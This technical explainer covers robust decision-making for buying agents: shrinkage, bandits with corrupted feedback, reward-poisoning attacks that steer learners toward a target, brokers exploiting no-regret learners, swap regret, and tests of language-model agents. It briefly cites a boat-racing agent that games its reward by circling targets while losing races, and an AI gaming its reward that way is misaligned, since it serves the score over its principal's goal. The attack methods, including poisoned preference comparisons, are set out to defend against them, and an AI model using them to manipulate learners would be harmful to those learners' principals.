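If the goods are all worth the same, $\tau$ is zero and the agent ignores its estimates. If $m$ is 100 and $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 10, it keeps half of each estimate's difference from $m$. The highest of ten estimates then averages about 122 dollars, which shrinks to 111, the average true value of the chosen goods. Picking the highest causes no further bias, because the formula already uses all the information the estimates contain about each product.

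Shrinkage can also change which product the agent picks. With the same $m$ and $\tau$, an estimate of 130 dollars with an error of 20 shrinks to 106, while an estimate of 115 with an error of 5 shrinks only to 112, so the agent should choose the second product. However, the agent will undervalue the rare product that really is exceptional, and the builder needs past data to set $m$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$.

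### When the seller picks what the agent sees

The formula assumes that nobody chose the offers based on the agent's errors in valuing them. Suppose a seller has a hundred products and knows both what each is worth and how the agent will value it, perhaps because she can run the same model. She offers only the product that the agent overestimates most. That product is worth 100 dollars on average, but the agent's estimate averages 125. Shrinkage reduces this to about 112.50, so the agent pays 112 and loses 12 dollars on average. With 10,000 products to choose from, the seller can find one that the agent still values at about 119 dollars after shrinkage.

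An agent that knew how the seller had picked the product could correct for that selection. In the example with a hundred products, it would subtract about 25 dollars from its estimate before shrinking it. But an agent rarely knows how many products the seller considered or how well she can predict its errors. If it makes the same correction when the seller is honest, it will turn down good deals. It might learn from past purchases which sellers to distrust, but only if it gets reliable feedback.

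A second valuation works better if the seller can't predict it. Its errors are then unrelated to her choice of product, so the agent can discard its first estimate and apply the formula to the new one. The second valuation must come from a different source, because the same model may repeat its mistake.

An independent appraisal costs money, and in the example with a hundred products it would save only about 12 dollars. For small purchases, having the agent search the seller's whole catalogue is cheaper. The agent then faces the ordinary optimizer's curse, which shrinkage can correct, unless the seller has also filled the catalogue with products the agent overvalues.

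## Learning from partial or corrupted feedback

An agent that buys from the same sellers for months can use the results to decide which of them to trust. But this feedback is partial, because the agent doesn't see how the offers it declined would have turned out. The feedback may also be corrupted if it comes through a hotel or broker that gains by changing it.

### Testing promises until they fail

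*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets a standard for agents that make a sequence of decisions and see only the reward, between 0 and 1, of the option they choose. The paper leaves the rewards of declined options undefined, because these can depend on the agent itself. For example, an agent might choose between a guaranteed reward of 1/2 and an option that gives a reward of 1 if the agent's own program would decline that option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that could predict its own choice perfectly would always prefer the option it was not going to choose.

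The agent attaches an estimate to each choice, which is the reward it expects. It also considers a list of hypotheses. These are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for it, such as "book the highest-rated hotel, which will be worth 0.7". The agent has to meet two requirements:

- It must not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate can't exceed its average reward.
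- It must cover every hypothesis on the list. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Each requirement is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and no hypothesis can promise more than an agent that always estimates 1. To meet both, the agent has to match any promise that proves reliable.

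Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account that receives a small allowance every round, and it bids the smaller of its balance and the reward it promises. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

Suppose one supplier always delivers a reward of 0.6, and another always promises 1 and delivers 0. One hypothesis recommends the first supplier and another recommends the second. Each hypothesis has an account that receives $1/n$ before round $n$.

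| Round | Bid for the reliable supplier | Bid for the unreliable supplier | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | **1.00** | 0 |
| 2 | **0.60** | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.60 | **0.83** | 0 |
| 4 | **0.60** | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 5 | **0.60** | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.60 | **0.62** | 0 |

The agent next tests the unreliable supplier in rounds 12, 23, 43 and 79, and each later gap is also about 80% longer than the one before. It runs 11 tests in 1,000 rounds. Each test reduces its total by 0.6, so it earns 593.4 instead of 600.

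The accounts also limit the damage if the unreliable supplier behaves differently, for example by delivering well at first and cheating later. The agent's estimate never falls below 0.6, because the reliable supplier's hypothesis always bids that much. Over 1,000 rounds, the estimates can exceed the rewards by no more than the allowance given to the other hypothesis, which totals about 7.5. The agent therefore earns at least 592.5 whatever the unreliable supplier does. This holds only if large orders count for more than small ones, since otherwise a supplier could cheat only on the large ones.

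### What the theorems promise

The main theorem applies when the agent can quickly identify, in every round, an option guaranteed to pay at least a certain amount. In the limit, the agent's average reward is then at least the average of those amounts. So an agent that can always decline and keep its money can't lose to money pumps or Dutch books forever. The agent also learns to take the certain 1/2 in the example above, and by the same reasoning it would learn to decline both of Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes.

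A similar theorem covers random payoffs, which the agent learns to value at their average. The theorem also covers payoffs that only look random to a computer with limited time. If the agent can repeatedly choose between 0.6 and the value of a remote binary digit of π, it learns to take the 0.6 without working out the digits.

An agent can meet the standard for all hypotheses that run within a given time limit, but it needs slightly more computing time than they do. Otherwise, a hypothesis could simulate the agent, promise a reward of 1, and always recommend an option the agent was not about to choose, so the agent would never test it.

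Oesterheld and colleagues also consider two such agents that play the same game repeatedly. Each is sure to average at least the payoff it could secure with a fixed action, whatever the other did. They could settle on almost any outcome that gives both more than that, including cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a principal can't tell from the theorem which outcome it will get.

The standard sets no deadline, and neither does logical induction, which partly inspired it. In one version of the auction, the hypothesis in place $i$ on the list receives $1/(i^2 n)$ in round $n$. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends a hotel worth 0.5, and the tenth recommends one worth 0.6. The tenth can't win until its balance passes 0.5, which takes about $3 \times 10^{21}$ rounds. A builder with a short list can give every hypothesis an equal allowance, as in the supplier example, but each one then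 adds to the testing required.

An agent gets no feedback on the options it declines, so it can't avoid losses from testing an unreliable supplier. If it stopped testing that supplier altogether, it would never find out that the supplier had improved.

### Bandit problems and early lies

To say how much an agent loses in a fixed number of rounds, theorists use the bandit problem, named after slot machines. An agent chooses one of $K$ options in each of $T$ rounds and sees only the reward of that option. Suppose each option has a fixed average reward, and let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the best average and that of option $i$. If the agent chooses option $i$ a total of $N_i$ times, its regret is

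$$R = \sum_i \Delta_i N_i$$

Regret is a poor measure of an agent's performance when someone sets the rewards by predicting what the agent will choose. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent that always takes option A gets 0.75 when B would have given it 1, while an agent that always takes B gets 0.25 when A would also have given it 0.25. The agent that always takes A has more regret but receives three times as much reward. For ordinary purchases, where the rewards don't depend on such predictions, regret measures what the principal loses.

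One standard method, active arm elimination, tries the options in rotation and drops any that does clearly worse than another. Dropping option $i$ takes about $\log T / \Delta_i^2$ tries, each adding $\Delta_i$ to the regret, so the option adds roughly $\log T / \Delta_i$ in total. Another common method, UCB (upper confidence bound), always picks the option with the highest plausible average and has similar regret.

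Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) point out in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* that both methods rely heavily on a few early results. If a competitor posts false reviews of the best hotel in the first few rounds, an elimination method drops it and never tries it again. The agent then loses money on every later booking, even though the later reviews are all honest. Their other example is click fraud, in which bots trigger an ad without clicking on it, so that it looks worse than a competitor's.

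They measure the lies with a corruption budget, which adds up the largest change in each round:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i \big|\text{reported reward}_{t,i} - \text{true reward}_{t,i}\big|$$

If someone changes a reward from 0.9 to 0.1 in 50 rounds, the total corruption $C$ is 40. The algorithm works without being given $C$. It runs several elimination procedures in parallel and uses some of them only rarely. A procedure that handles 1% of the rounds receives, on average, 1% of the corruption. It learns slowly but reliably, and when it drops an option, the faster procedures must drop it too.

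The regret grows in proportion to $C$. Lykouris and colleagues show that this is unavoidable for any algorithm whose regret is of order $\log T$ when the feedback is uncorrupted. But their bound also multiplies $C$ by the number of options and by the sum of $1/\Delta_i$. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) removed the sum as a multiplier of $C$, and *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removed the number of options. The following table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Its example has ten options, nine of which are worse than the best by 0.2, and a budget of 50.

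| Algorithm | Regret over a long run | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | $K C \sum 1/\Delta_i$ | 22,500 |
| *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* | $K C + \sum 1/\Delta_i$ | 545 |
| Hu and Chen | $C + \sum 1/\Delta_i$ | 95 |

The 2019 algorithm works in stages whose length depends on the reports, so an attacker can lengthen a stage and make the agent try bad options more often. Hu and Chen fix the lengths in advance and give any spare rounds to the option that currently looks best. They say that methods from 2021 and 2024 had already achieved a slightly better regret bound, but have to solve an optimization problem in every round. Hu and Chen's method also works for several copies of an agent that share their results. With ten copies, each has about a tenth of the regret of an agent working alone.

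A builder should check whether a bound measures regret in reported rewards or in true average rewards, since the principal cares about the true averages. Lykouris and colleagues use reported rewards, while Hu and Chen use true averages. The two measures of regret can differ by an amount of order $C$.

### Steering an agent with small lies

In these results, the attacker must choose its lies before the algorithm randomly picks an option. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees the choice and the true result before lying, as a broker that passes on guest reviews would. The attacker wants the agent to settle on a target, such as a worse hotel.

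The attacker leaves reports about the target unchanged. When the algorithm picks another hotel, the attacker lowers the report just enough to keep that hotel's average clearly below the target's. The algorithm then picks that hotel less and less often, so the attacker seldom has to lie again. Raising the target's reports would require far more lying, because the attacker would have to lie every time the algorithm picked the target.

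Against UCB and epsilon-greedy, another common method, the total change an attacker needs to make grows only with $\log T$. Suppose hotel A is worth 0.8 on average and hotel B 0.6, single stays vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an agent that uses UCB makes a million bookings. According to the theorem for UCB, with a probability of at least 95%, an attacker can make the agent book B all but about 126 times by changing the reports by a total of at most about 62 points. The principal loses almost 200,000 points.

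This attack assumes that a report can be any number. A fixed rating scale would limit the size of each lie, but the early lies that defeat elimination methods fit within such a scale.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) later reduced the total change an attacker needs even further, to the order of $\sqrt{\log T}$. Bandit algorithms that make no assumptions about how rewards arise are also vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that an attacker can steer any algorithm whose average regret goes to zero, with changes that become negligible per round. The attack works because such an algorithm learns to favor the option with the best reported rewards, and the altered reports make the attacker's target that option.

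### The price of not knowing how many lies to expect

An agent can learn about hotels it hasn't tried if it describes each hotel by $d$ features, such as price, noise and distance, and learns a weight for each feature. The budget version of this problem now has bounds that hold even if the attacker sees each choice. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) gives the best possible regret, up to logarithmic factors, as

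$$d\sqrt{T} + dC$$

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) extends this to cases where the weights change arbitrarily from round to round. With $K$ options, its bound is $\sqrt{dT \log K} + dC$. The previous bound's first term was $\sqrt{d^3 T}$, which is 100 times $\sqrt{dT}$ for an agent that uses 100 features.

Algorithms with the $d\sqrt{T} + dC$ bound need a value for $C$ in advance. An estimate that is too high is safe but increases the regret. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) describes a trade-off that He and colleagues first proved in 2022 for algorithms without a preset $C$. If such an algorithm has regret of at most $R$ when the feedback is honest, an attacker who sees its choices can make it lose a fixed share of the possible reward per round, on average,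 with a corruption budget of order $R/d$. For an agent with 10 features and a regret of 1,000 under honest feedback, that budget is around 100, regardless of the number of rounds.

Agents that do better with honest sellers are easier to fool, because an efficient learner seldom checks the options it believes are bad, and an attacker only has to falsify those few checks.

Agents that sell have the same problem. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) compares a buyer who will pay up to 1/2 with one who will pay up to 1. The agent can tell them apart only by asking for more than 1/2, which loses the sale if it faces the first buyer. An agent that keeps such losses very low will rarely try a high price, so a few false refusals can keep it selling to the second buyer at half of what that buyer would pay. Randomizing the prices doesn't remove this cost if the guarantee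 has to hold with high probability, even when the attacker must plan all its lies in advance.

### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two hotels they liked better than to score either one. Dueling bandits are bandit problems with this kind of feedback. Developers also train language models on such comparisons, so a false comparison can affect both an agent's bookings and its underlying model.

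*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) considers an attacker who sees both options and the true answer, and can reverse up to $C$ answers. Its algorithm gives less weight to a comparison when it has little data on similar pairs, because one false answer could then change its estimates a lot. Its regret is about $d\sqrt{T} + dC$, which is close to the best possible. With $d = 5$ features and $T = 10{,}000$ comparisons, both terms equal 500 when $C$ is 100, so an attacker who reverses 1% of the answers doubles the bound. Both terms also grow if the options can differ so much that the answer is nearly certain, since such comparisons reveal little about the size of the difference.

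Guests may also take weeks to answer. Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, obtains a bound of

$$d\,(\sqrt{T} + C + D)$$

where $D$ is the average delay if the delays are random, and the square root of the total delay if an attacker chooses them. If an attacker delays 10,000 answers by four rounds each, $D$ is 200, twice as large as $\sqrt{T}$. The algorithm doesn't need to know which kind of delay it faces, but the theory sets one of its parameters from the size of the corruption and delay budgets.

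Asking more people helps only if their errors differ. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider $M$ sources that each compare the agent's behaviour with a fixed reference in $T$ rounds. Each source's probability of preferring the agent's behaviour may differ from the correct one by a total of at most $\omega$. Their algorithm's regret is about

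$$\sqrt{T/M} + \omega$$

With 10,000 rounds, 4 sources and $\omega = 100$, this regret bound is 150. With 100 sources it is still 110, because all the sources may lean the same way. How the agent combines the answers matters more here than the number of sources. Pooling them and treating them as unbiased can lead to regret of order $\omega\sqrt{T}$, which is 10,000 in this example, as much as the agent could lose by choosing badly in every round.

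### When the feedback is permanently wrong

A corruption budget is useful only if most of the feedback is accurate. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) drop that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, the feedback about an option can be wrong every time the agent chooses it. Such errors can occur without an attacker. In one of their examples, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, earning a high score while losing every race.

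If reports can be corrupted without limit, every agent's worst-case regret is provably at least half that of the worst possible agent. Suppose the reports always give hotel A a 1 and hotel B a 0, and they may be either true or the exact opposite of the truth. The agent sees the same reports in both cases, so it makes the same choices. Each booking is worth 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so over $T$ bookings the agent's totals for the two cases add up to $T$. In at least one case it therefore earns no more than $T/2$, when it could have earned $T$. Bounds based on a corruption budget $C$ don't help, because $C$ equals $T$ if every report is reversed.

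Limiting the number of corrupt options doesn't ensure good decisions either. Everitt and colleagues describe environments with many good options, at most two corrupt ones, and no way for the agent to get stuck. Even there, an agent that uses Bayes' rule to infer the true rewards can do almost as badly as possible. With ten options that might be corrupt, its regret can approach 0.9 per round. This happens because the agent learns about each option only by choosing it, so when an option's observed reward is false, no other evidence contradicts it.

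The guarantee returns if the agent can learn about an option from sources other than the option itself. Suppose hotel A rates itself 0 (bad), hotel B rates itself 1 (good), and at most one of them is wrong. Both ratings could be right, both hotels could be good, or both could be bad. Now suppose that two review services each cover both hotels, that at most one service is corrupt, and that both give A a 0 and B a 1. These ratings must be right, because if either were wrong, both services would be corrupt.

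If the services disagree, the agent needs a third. In general, when at most $q$ sources are corrupt, Everitt and colleagues require reports about each option from more than $2q$ sources, or from one source known to be safe. With more than $2q$ sources, the honest ones outnumber the corrupt ones, so a majority vote gives the true reward. Under either condition, the agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time, and its average regret goes to zero.

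The proof assumes that honest sources always agree, but real guests don't, so an agent would have to average many reviews from each source before taking a vote across sources. The builder also has to estimate how many sources a single counterparty can corrupt. Five review sites that copy from the same database can all be wrong at once, and a broker facing three independent sites needs to bribe only two. A principal can provide the safe source by having someone it trusts inspect a random sample of stays and send the results directly to the agent. The agent can then learn the truth about the inspected hotels even if every review site is corrupt.

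## Learning against an opponent who plans around the learning rule

An opponent can mislead a learning agent without falsifying any feedback. If it knows how the agent learns, it can behave one way until the agent relies on that behaviour, then switch. Game theorists model this as a repeated game. In each round, the agent and the opponent choose at the same time, and their choices together determine what each earns.

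### Regret and swap regret

When an opponent influences the rewards, an option no longer has a fixed average, so theorists define regret using the actual rewards in each round. Suppose the agent picks option $i_t$ in round $t$, when option $j$ would have earned it $r_{j,t}$. Its regret after $T$ rounds is how much more the best single option would have earned:

$$\text{Regret} = \max_j \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r_{j,t} - r_{i_t,t}\big)$$

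Swap regret allows a different substitute for each option the agent used. A substitution rule $\pi$ might say "replace C with B wherever the agent chose C, and leave the rest alone". Swap regret is the gain from the best such rule:

$$\text{Swap regret} = \max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r_{\pi(i_t),t} - r_{i_t,t}\big)$$

Suppose an agent buys from supplier A twice and then from supplier C twice. The table shows how many dollars it would have earned by buying from each supplier, with its choices in bold.

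| Supplier | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **10** | **10** | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| C | 5 | 5 | **5** | **5** | 20 |

The agent earned 30 dollars. Always using B, the best single supplier, would also have earned it 30, so its regret is zero. But if it had used B every time it used C, it would have earned 40, so its swap regret is 10. Both measures assume that the suppliers would have behaved the same way whatever the agent bought.

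A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round goes to zero whatever the opponent does. The algorithm has to choose at random, because otherwise an opponent could predict each choice and make that option worth nothing and every other option worth a dollar. The agent would then earn nothing, although choosing some single option every round would have earned it at least 50 cents a round on average.

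One common no-regret algorithm, exponential weights, gives each option a weight that grows by a fixed percentage for every dollar the option would have earned so far. It then picks options with probabilities proportional to their weights. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that with $k$ options, $n$ rounds and payoffs between 0 and $h$, its average regret is at most

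$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}$$

With three options worth up to a dollar each, that is about 2 cents a round over 10,000 rounds.

The method also works if the agent sees only the results of its own choices. The agent divides each result by the probability with which it picked that option. For example, if it picks an option a fifth of the time and earns 5 dollars each time, it records 25 dollars for that option in those rounds and 0 in the others, so the option's average is still 5 dollars.

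### How a broker can profit from a no-regret learner

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives a game in which an opponent can exploit many no-regret algorithms. In a hotel version of the game, a broker puts a promotion on hotel A or hotel B each day, and at the same time the agent books A, B or C. Each cell shows the broker's profit, then the agent's, in dollars.

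| | Agent books A | Agent books B | Agent books C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion at A | 0, 0.10 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Promotion at B | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The broker earns money only if the agent books C while the promotion is at B. But an agent that expected the promotion at B would book B.

The broker's Stackelberg value is the most it can earn per day by committing to a fixed policy to which the agent responds as well as possible. Suppose it promotes B with probability $q$. If $q$ is above 1/2, the agent books B and the broker loses 2 dollars. If $q$ is 1/2 or less, the broker earns nothing when the agent books A, and when the agent books C it earns an average of

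$$2q - 2(1-q) = 4q - 2 \le 0$$

So its Stackelberg value is 0. It can get this, for example, by always promoting A.

The broker can do much better by changing its policy halfway through. Suppose it promotes A for 500 days and B for the next 500. For simplicity, assume the agent books whichever hotel would have earned it the most in total so far.

| Days | Promotion | Agent books | Broker earns | Agent earns | Totals for A, B, C at the end |
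|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | A | A | 0 | 50 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | B | A | 0 | −50 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | B | C | 900 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

By day 550, hotel A no longer has the highest total. Hotel B is now the best choice every day, but its total still includes the 500 days when booking it would have lost the agent a dollar a day. The agent therefore books C, and B's total reaches C's only on the last day. The broker earns 900 dollars, whereas no fixed policy would have earned it anything against an agent that responded well.

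The agent earns nothing overall. Booking B or C every day would also have earned nothing, so its regret is zero. But booking B on the days when it booked C would have earned it 450 dollars more, so its swap regret is 450 dollars.

Deng and colleagues prove that this kind of schedule works against any mean-based algorithm, meaning one that rarely picks an option whose total is well behind the best. Exponential weights and several other standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. These algorithms change their choices gradually, so the broker would earn noticeably less than 900 dollars in only 1,000 days. Over longer runs, the broker's average earnings approach 90 cents a day.

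The broker needs to know roughly what each hotel is worth to the agent, but not which mean-based algorithm the agent uses. It can then track the same totals as the agent and predict when the agent will switch. Finding the best schedule for an arbitrary game is harder, and Deng and colleagues left open whether it can be computed at all.

The agent can lose much more than in this game. Hartline describes a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues in which a seller deals repeatedly with a mean-based buyer. The seller can plan around the buyer's learning to take almost all of the value the buyer gets from the goods, which is more than it could earn from any fixed price.

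### How low swap regret limits the opponent

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one whose average swap regret goes to zero. The agent runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each option. The copy for option A covers the days when the agent books A, so it weights each day's results by the probability that the agent booked A that day. If this copy has low regret, no single substitute for A would have done much better on those days.

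The agent has to choose its probabilities so that it books each hotel as often as it consults that hotel's copy. Suppose there are two hotels. Copy A recommends A with probability 0.9, and copy B recommends A with probability 0.3. If the agent consults copy A with probability 0.75 and copy B otherwise, it books A with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75$$

which matches how often it consults copy A.

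This defeats the broker's schedule. Copy C gives little weight to days when the agent was unlikely to book C, so B's early losses hardly affect it. When the agent starts booking C, copy C quickly learns that B earns a dollar more a day, and the agent moves to B. The broker then loses 2 dollars a day.

Deng and colleagues prove that if an agent's average swap regret goes to zero, no opponent can average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. The proof groups the rounds by the agent's choice. In the rounds where the agent chose some option C, the opponent played its own options in certain proportions. If C was the agent's best response to those proportions, the opponent's average in these rounds can't exceed its Stackelberg value, because it could have committed to the same proportions as a fixed policy. If C wasn't the best response, the agent would have gained by playing another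 option in those rounds, which adds to its swap regret. An agent with low swap regret can have only relatively few such rounds, so they hardly affect the opponent's average.

Under mild conditions, the opponent can also use a fixed policy to get at least about its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. A learning algorithm therefore can't, in general, guarantee a lower cap on the opponent's payoff without giving up the no-regret guarantee.

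Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection when the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, so that any gain for the opponent is a loss for the agent. It also does so when the agent has only two options, such as accepting or declining a standard offer. The only three substitution rules are then to always use the first option, always use the second, or exchange them. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two rules, so if neither of those gains much, exchanging them can't either.

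For more than two options, low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an algorithm can have a swap regret of $R$, there is some game in which an opponent can earn $R/2$ more than its Stackelberg value over the whole run. An algorithm with a swap regret of 450, as in the hotel game, could therefore let an opponent earn at least 225 dollars extra in some game. That game may not resemble the agent's actual work, and the proof gives the opponent $2^N$ options when the agent has $N$. A builder who knows exactly which games the agent will play might therefore be able to use a simpler algorithm.

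Low swap regret takes longer to achieve. Hartline gives a bound on average swap regret of

$$2h\sqrt{\frac{k \ln k}{n}}$$

which is $\sqrt{k}$ times the bound for ordinary regret. With 100 options, the agent needs 100 times as many rounds to get the same guarantee.

### When the protection is slow

An opponent can gain a lot even when the agent's swap regret is small. Suppose a seller earns $1 whenever the agent accepts its default delivery service, and the agent would save 1 cent by choosing another. The seller's Stackelberg value is 0, because an agent that responded perfectly would never accept the default. But if the agent's average swap regret is half a cent a round, it could accept the default half the time, which would earn the seller 50 cents a round.

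This follows an example from Hartline, in which the agent can save at most $\varepsilon$ and an average swap regret of $r$ can give the seller $r/\varepsilon$ per round. To guarantee that the seller earns at most 5 cents a round, the agent would have to reduce its swap regret to a twentieth of a cent. If its algorithm is set up for payoffs of up to a dollar, the bound above guarantees this only after about 22 million rounds. The principal loses at most 1 cent a round in the meantime, even if the agent always accepts the default, so the long wait matters mainly if the principal cares about what the seller gains.

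### Private information and sequences of moves

The theorem about swap regret assumes that the same simple game repeats. Many agents instead play Bayesian games, in which they have private information that changes each round, such as how urgently the principal needs a room. Mansour and colleagues show that even if an agent runs a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each level of urgency, an opponent can sometimes earn an average of more than its Stackelberg value per round.

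Swap regret has no single natural definition in these games. Suppose an agent buys half the time, whether or not the need is urgent. It might be switching between "always buy" and "never buy", or between "buy only if urgent" and "buy only if not urgent". A rule that replaces one complete plan with another gives different results in the two cases, although the agent buys equally often in both.

Mansour and colleagues propose a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, and show that keeping it low limits the opponent to its Stackelberg value. But their algorithm has to process every complete plan. With five options and ten levels of urgency, there are $5^{10}$ plans, almost 10 million.

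*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more practical measure, profile swap regret. This is the agent's regret when the record of both players' moves is broken down in whatever way makes that regret smallest. In two-player Bayesian games, and in games such as bargaining where players make several moves in sequence, keeping profile swap regret low is necessary and sufficient to stop an opponent from gaining by manipulation. The paper's algorithm runs in polynomial time and limits the opponent's total extra gain over $T$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{dT}$, where $d$ measures the size of the game.

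The algorithm works only if the agent can observe the opponent's actual moves. An agent that observes only its own possible rewards needs the stronger measure. Profile swap regret is also NP-hard to calculate from a record of play, so someone vetting a finished agent can't expect to measure it from the logs, though a builder can still choose an algorithm with a proven guarantee.

### Several agents at once

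An opponent may be able to manipulate a group of agents even if each has low swap regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a matching game. Suppose the owner of an online marketplace discounts one of two products each day. Two agents working for different firms each earn a dollar for choosing the discounted product. The owner earns a dollar if they choose different products.

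Both agents use Blum and Mansour's method with exponential weights. They see the same history, so they have the same probability $p$ of choosing the first product, but they randomize separately. The owner's expected profit is

$$2p(1-p)$$

which is highest, at 50 cents, when $p$ is 1/2.

The owner can keep $p$ near 1/2 by discounting the products on alternate days, because neither product is ever more than one discount ahead. A fixed policy, such as tossing a fair coin each day, does worse because one product will usually get ahead by chance, typically by around 100 discounts after 10,000 days. The agents then favour that product and agree more often. If $p$ rises to 0.62, for example, the owner's expected profit falls to 47 cents.

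Alternating the discounts therefore beats every fixed policy, so the owner gains by planning around the agents' learning. Collina and colleagues prove a gain of only about a thousandth of a cent a day, though the true figure is probably larger. This is the gain over fixed policies used against these particular agents, not over the owner's Stackelberg value. The owner would earn a dollar a day if it tossed a coin and the agents, having no reason to prefer either product, always chose different ones.

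The agents can protect themselves jointly, but they have to compute a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can give this protection in every game unless there is an efficient way to find Nash equilibria, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is easier if the agents can share private random numbers, because they can then act as a single learner. A firm that runs several copies of an agent can arrange this, but competitors may not trust each other enough, and regulators often restrict what they may share.

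### What a capped opponent means for the principal

Limiting the opponent's profit doesn't necessarily help the principal. In the hotel game, the broker's schedule left the agent with nothing. If the agent had low swap regret, the broker could earn no more than 0 a day. Against a broker that maximized profit, the agent would still earn between 0 and 10 cents a day.

The agent can do better by offering the broker a deal. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, describe algorithms that propose a particular pattern of play and fall back on no-swap-regret learning if the opponent departs from it. In the hotel game, the agent could propose the following pattern for every 100 days:

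| Days | Promotion | Agent books | Broker earns | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | A | A | 0 | 3.20 |
| 33 | B | B | −66 | 33 |
| 35 | B | C | 70 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **4** | **36.20** |

The broker earns 4 dollars if it cooperates and can't expect to earn anything in the long run if it doesn't. The agent earns about 36 cents a day. It has no regret, since booking B every day would have earned it only 36 dollars. But its swap regret is 35 dollars, because booking B would have earned more on the days it booked C. An auditor who looked only at swap regret would therefore fail the agent that earns the principal more.

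To design such a deal, the agent needs some idea of what the opponent wants. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider assume the agent knows a list of possible opponents and how likely each one is. Their method can efficiently find the no-regret algorithm that earns the agent the most, provided each opponent knows the algorithm and responds in its own best interest. They also cite an earlier result that in some games, standard algorithms such as exponential weights are not the best choice, whatever the agent believes about its opponents.

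### Evidence from language models

Language-model agents often learn by reading a record of earlier rounds, so these theorems apply to them only if their choices happen to have low regret. Park and colleagues studied the regret of language-model agents in 2024. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing* (2025) builds on that work with groups of identical agents in a repeated routing game. The paper varies whether the record shows an agent's payoffs or its regret, and whether it includes the other agents' actions. This choice matters to a builder because an agent that sees only each hotel's total so far can't tell that B became the better choice on day 501.

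*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives a more hopeful theoretical result. If agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and gradually learn to respond well to one another, their play eventually resembles a Nash equilibrium. The paper tests Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games, comparing the base model with a version that reasons only about the current round and a version that infers the other player's strategy and plans ahead. But the model plays against copies of itself, so these tests can't show how it would cope with an opponent that had studied how it learns.

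*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) measures how well models play a single round. Its metric is exploitability, which is how much a player could gain by deviating from the model's answer, and a game counts as solved if exploitability is below 0.10. After training on games with two or three options per player, a model solved 61% of unseen games with five to seven options, up from 2% before training. It solved only 7% of games with 12 options. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop, since the model solved 83% of three-option games padded to the same length. Even a perfect score on single rounds wouldn't show low regret over repeated play, because the broker's schedule exploits the agent's memory of earlier rounds.

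Developers may eventually be able to train for low swap regret directly. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) proposes a training penalty based on swap regret and analyses its effect on a very small model with one layer of attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. It finds settings at which such a model carries out a form of swap-regret learning. Commercial language models have many more layers, so the result is far from a guarantee for a deployed agent.

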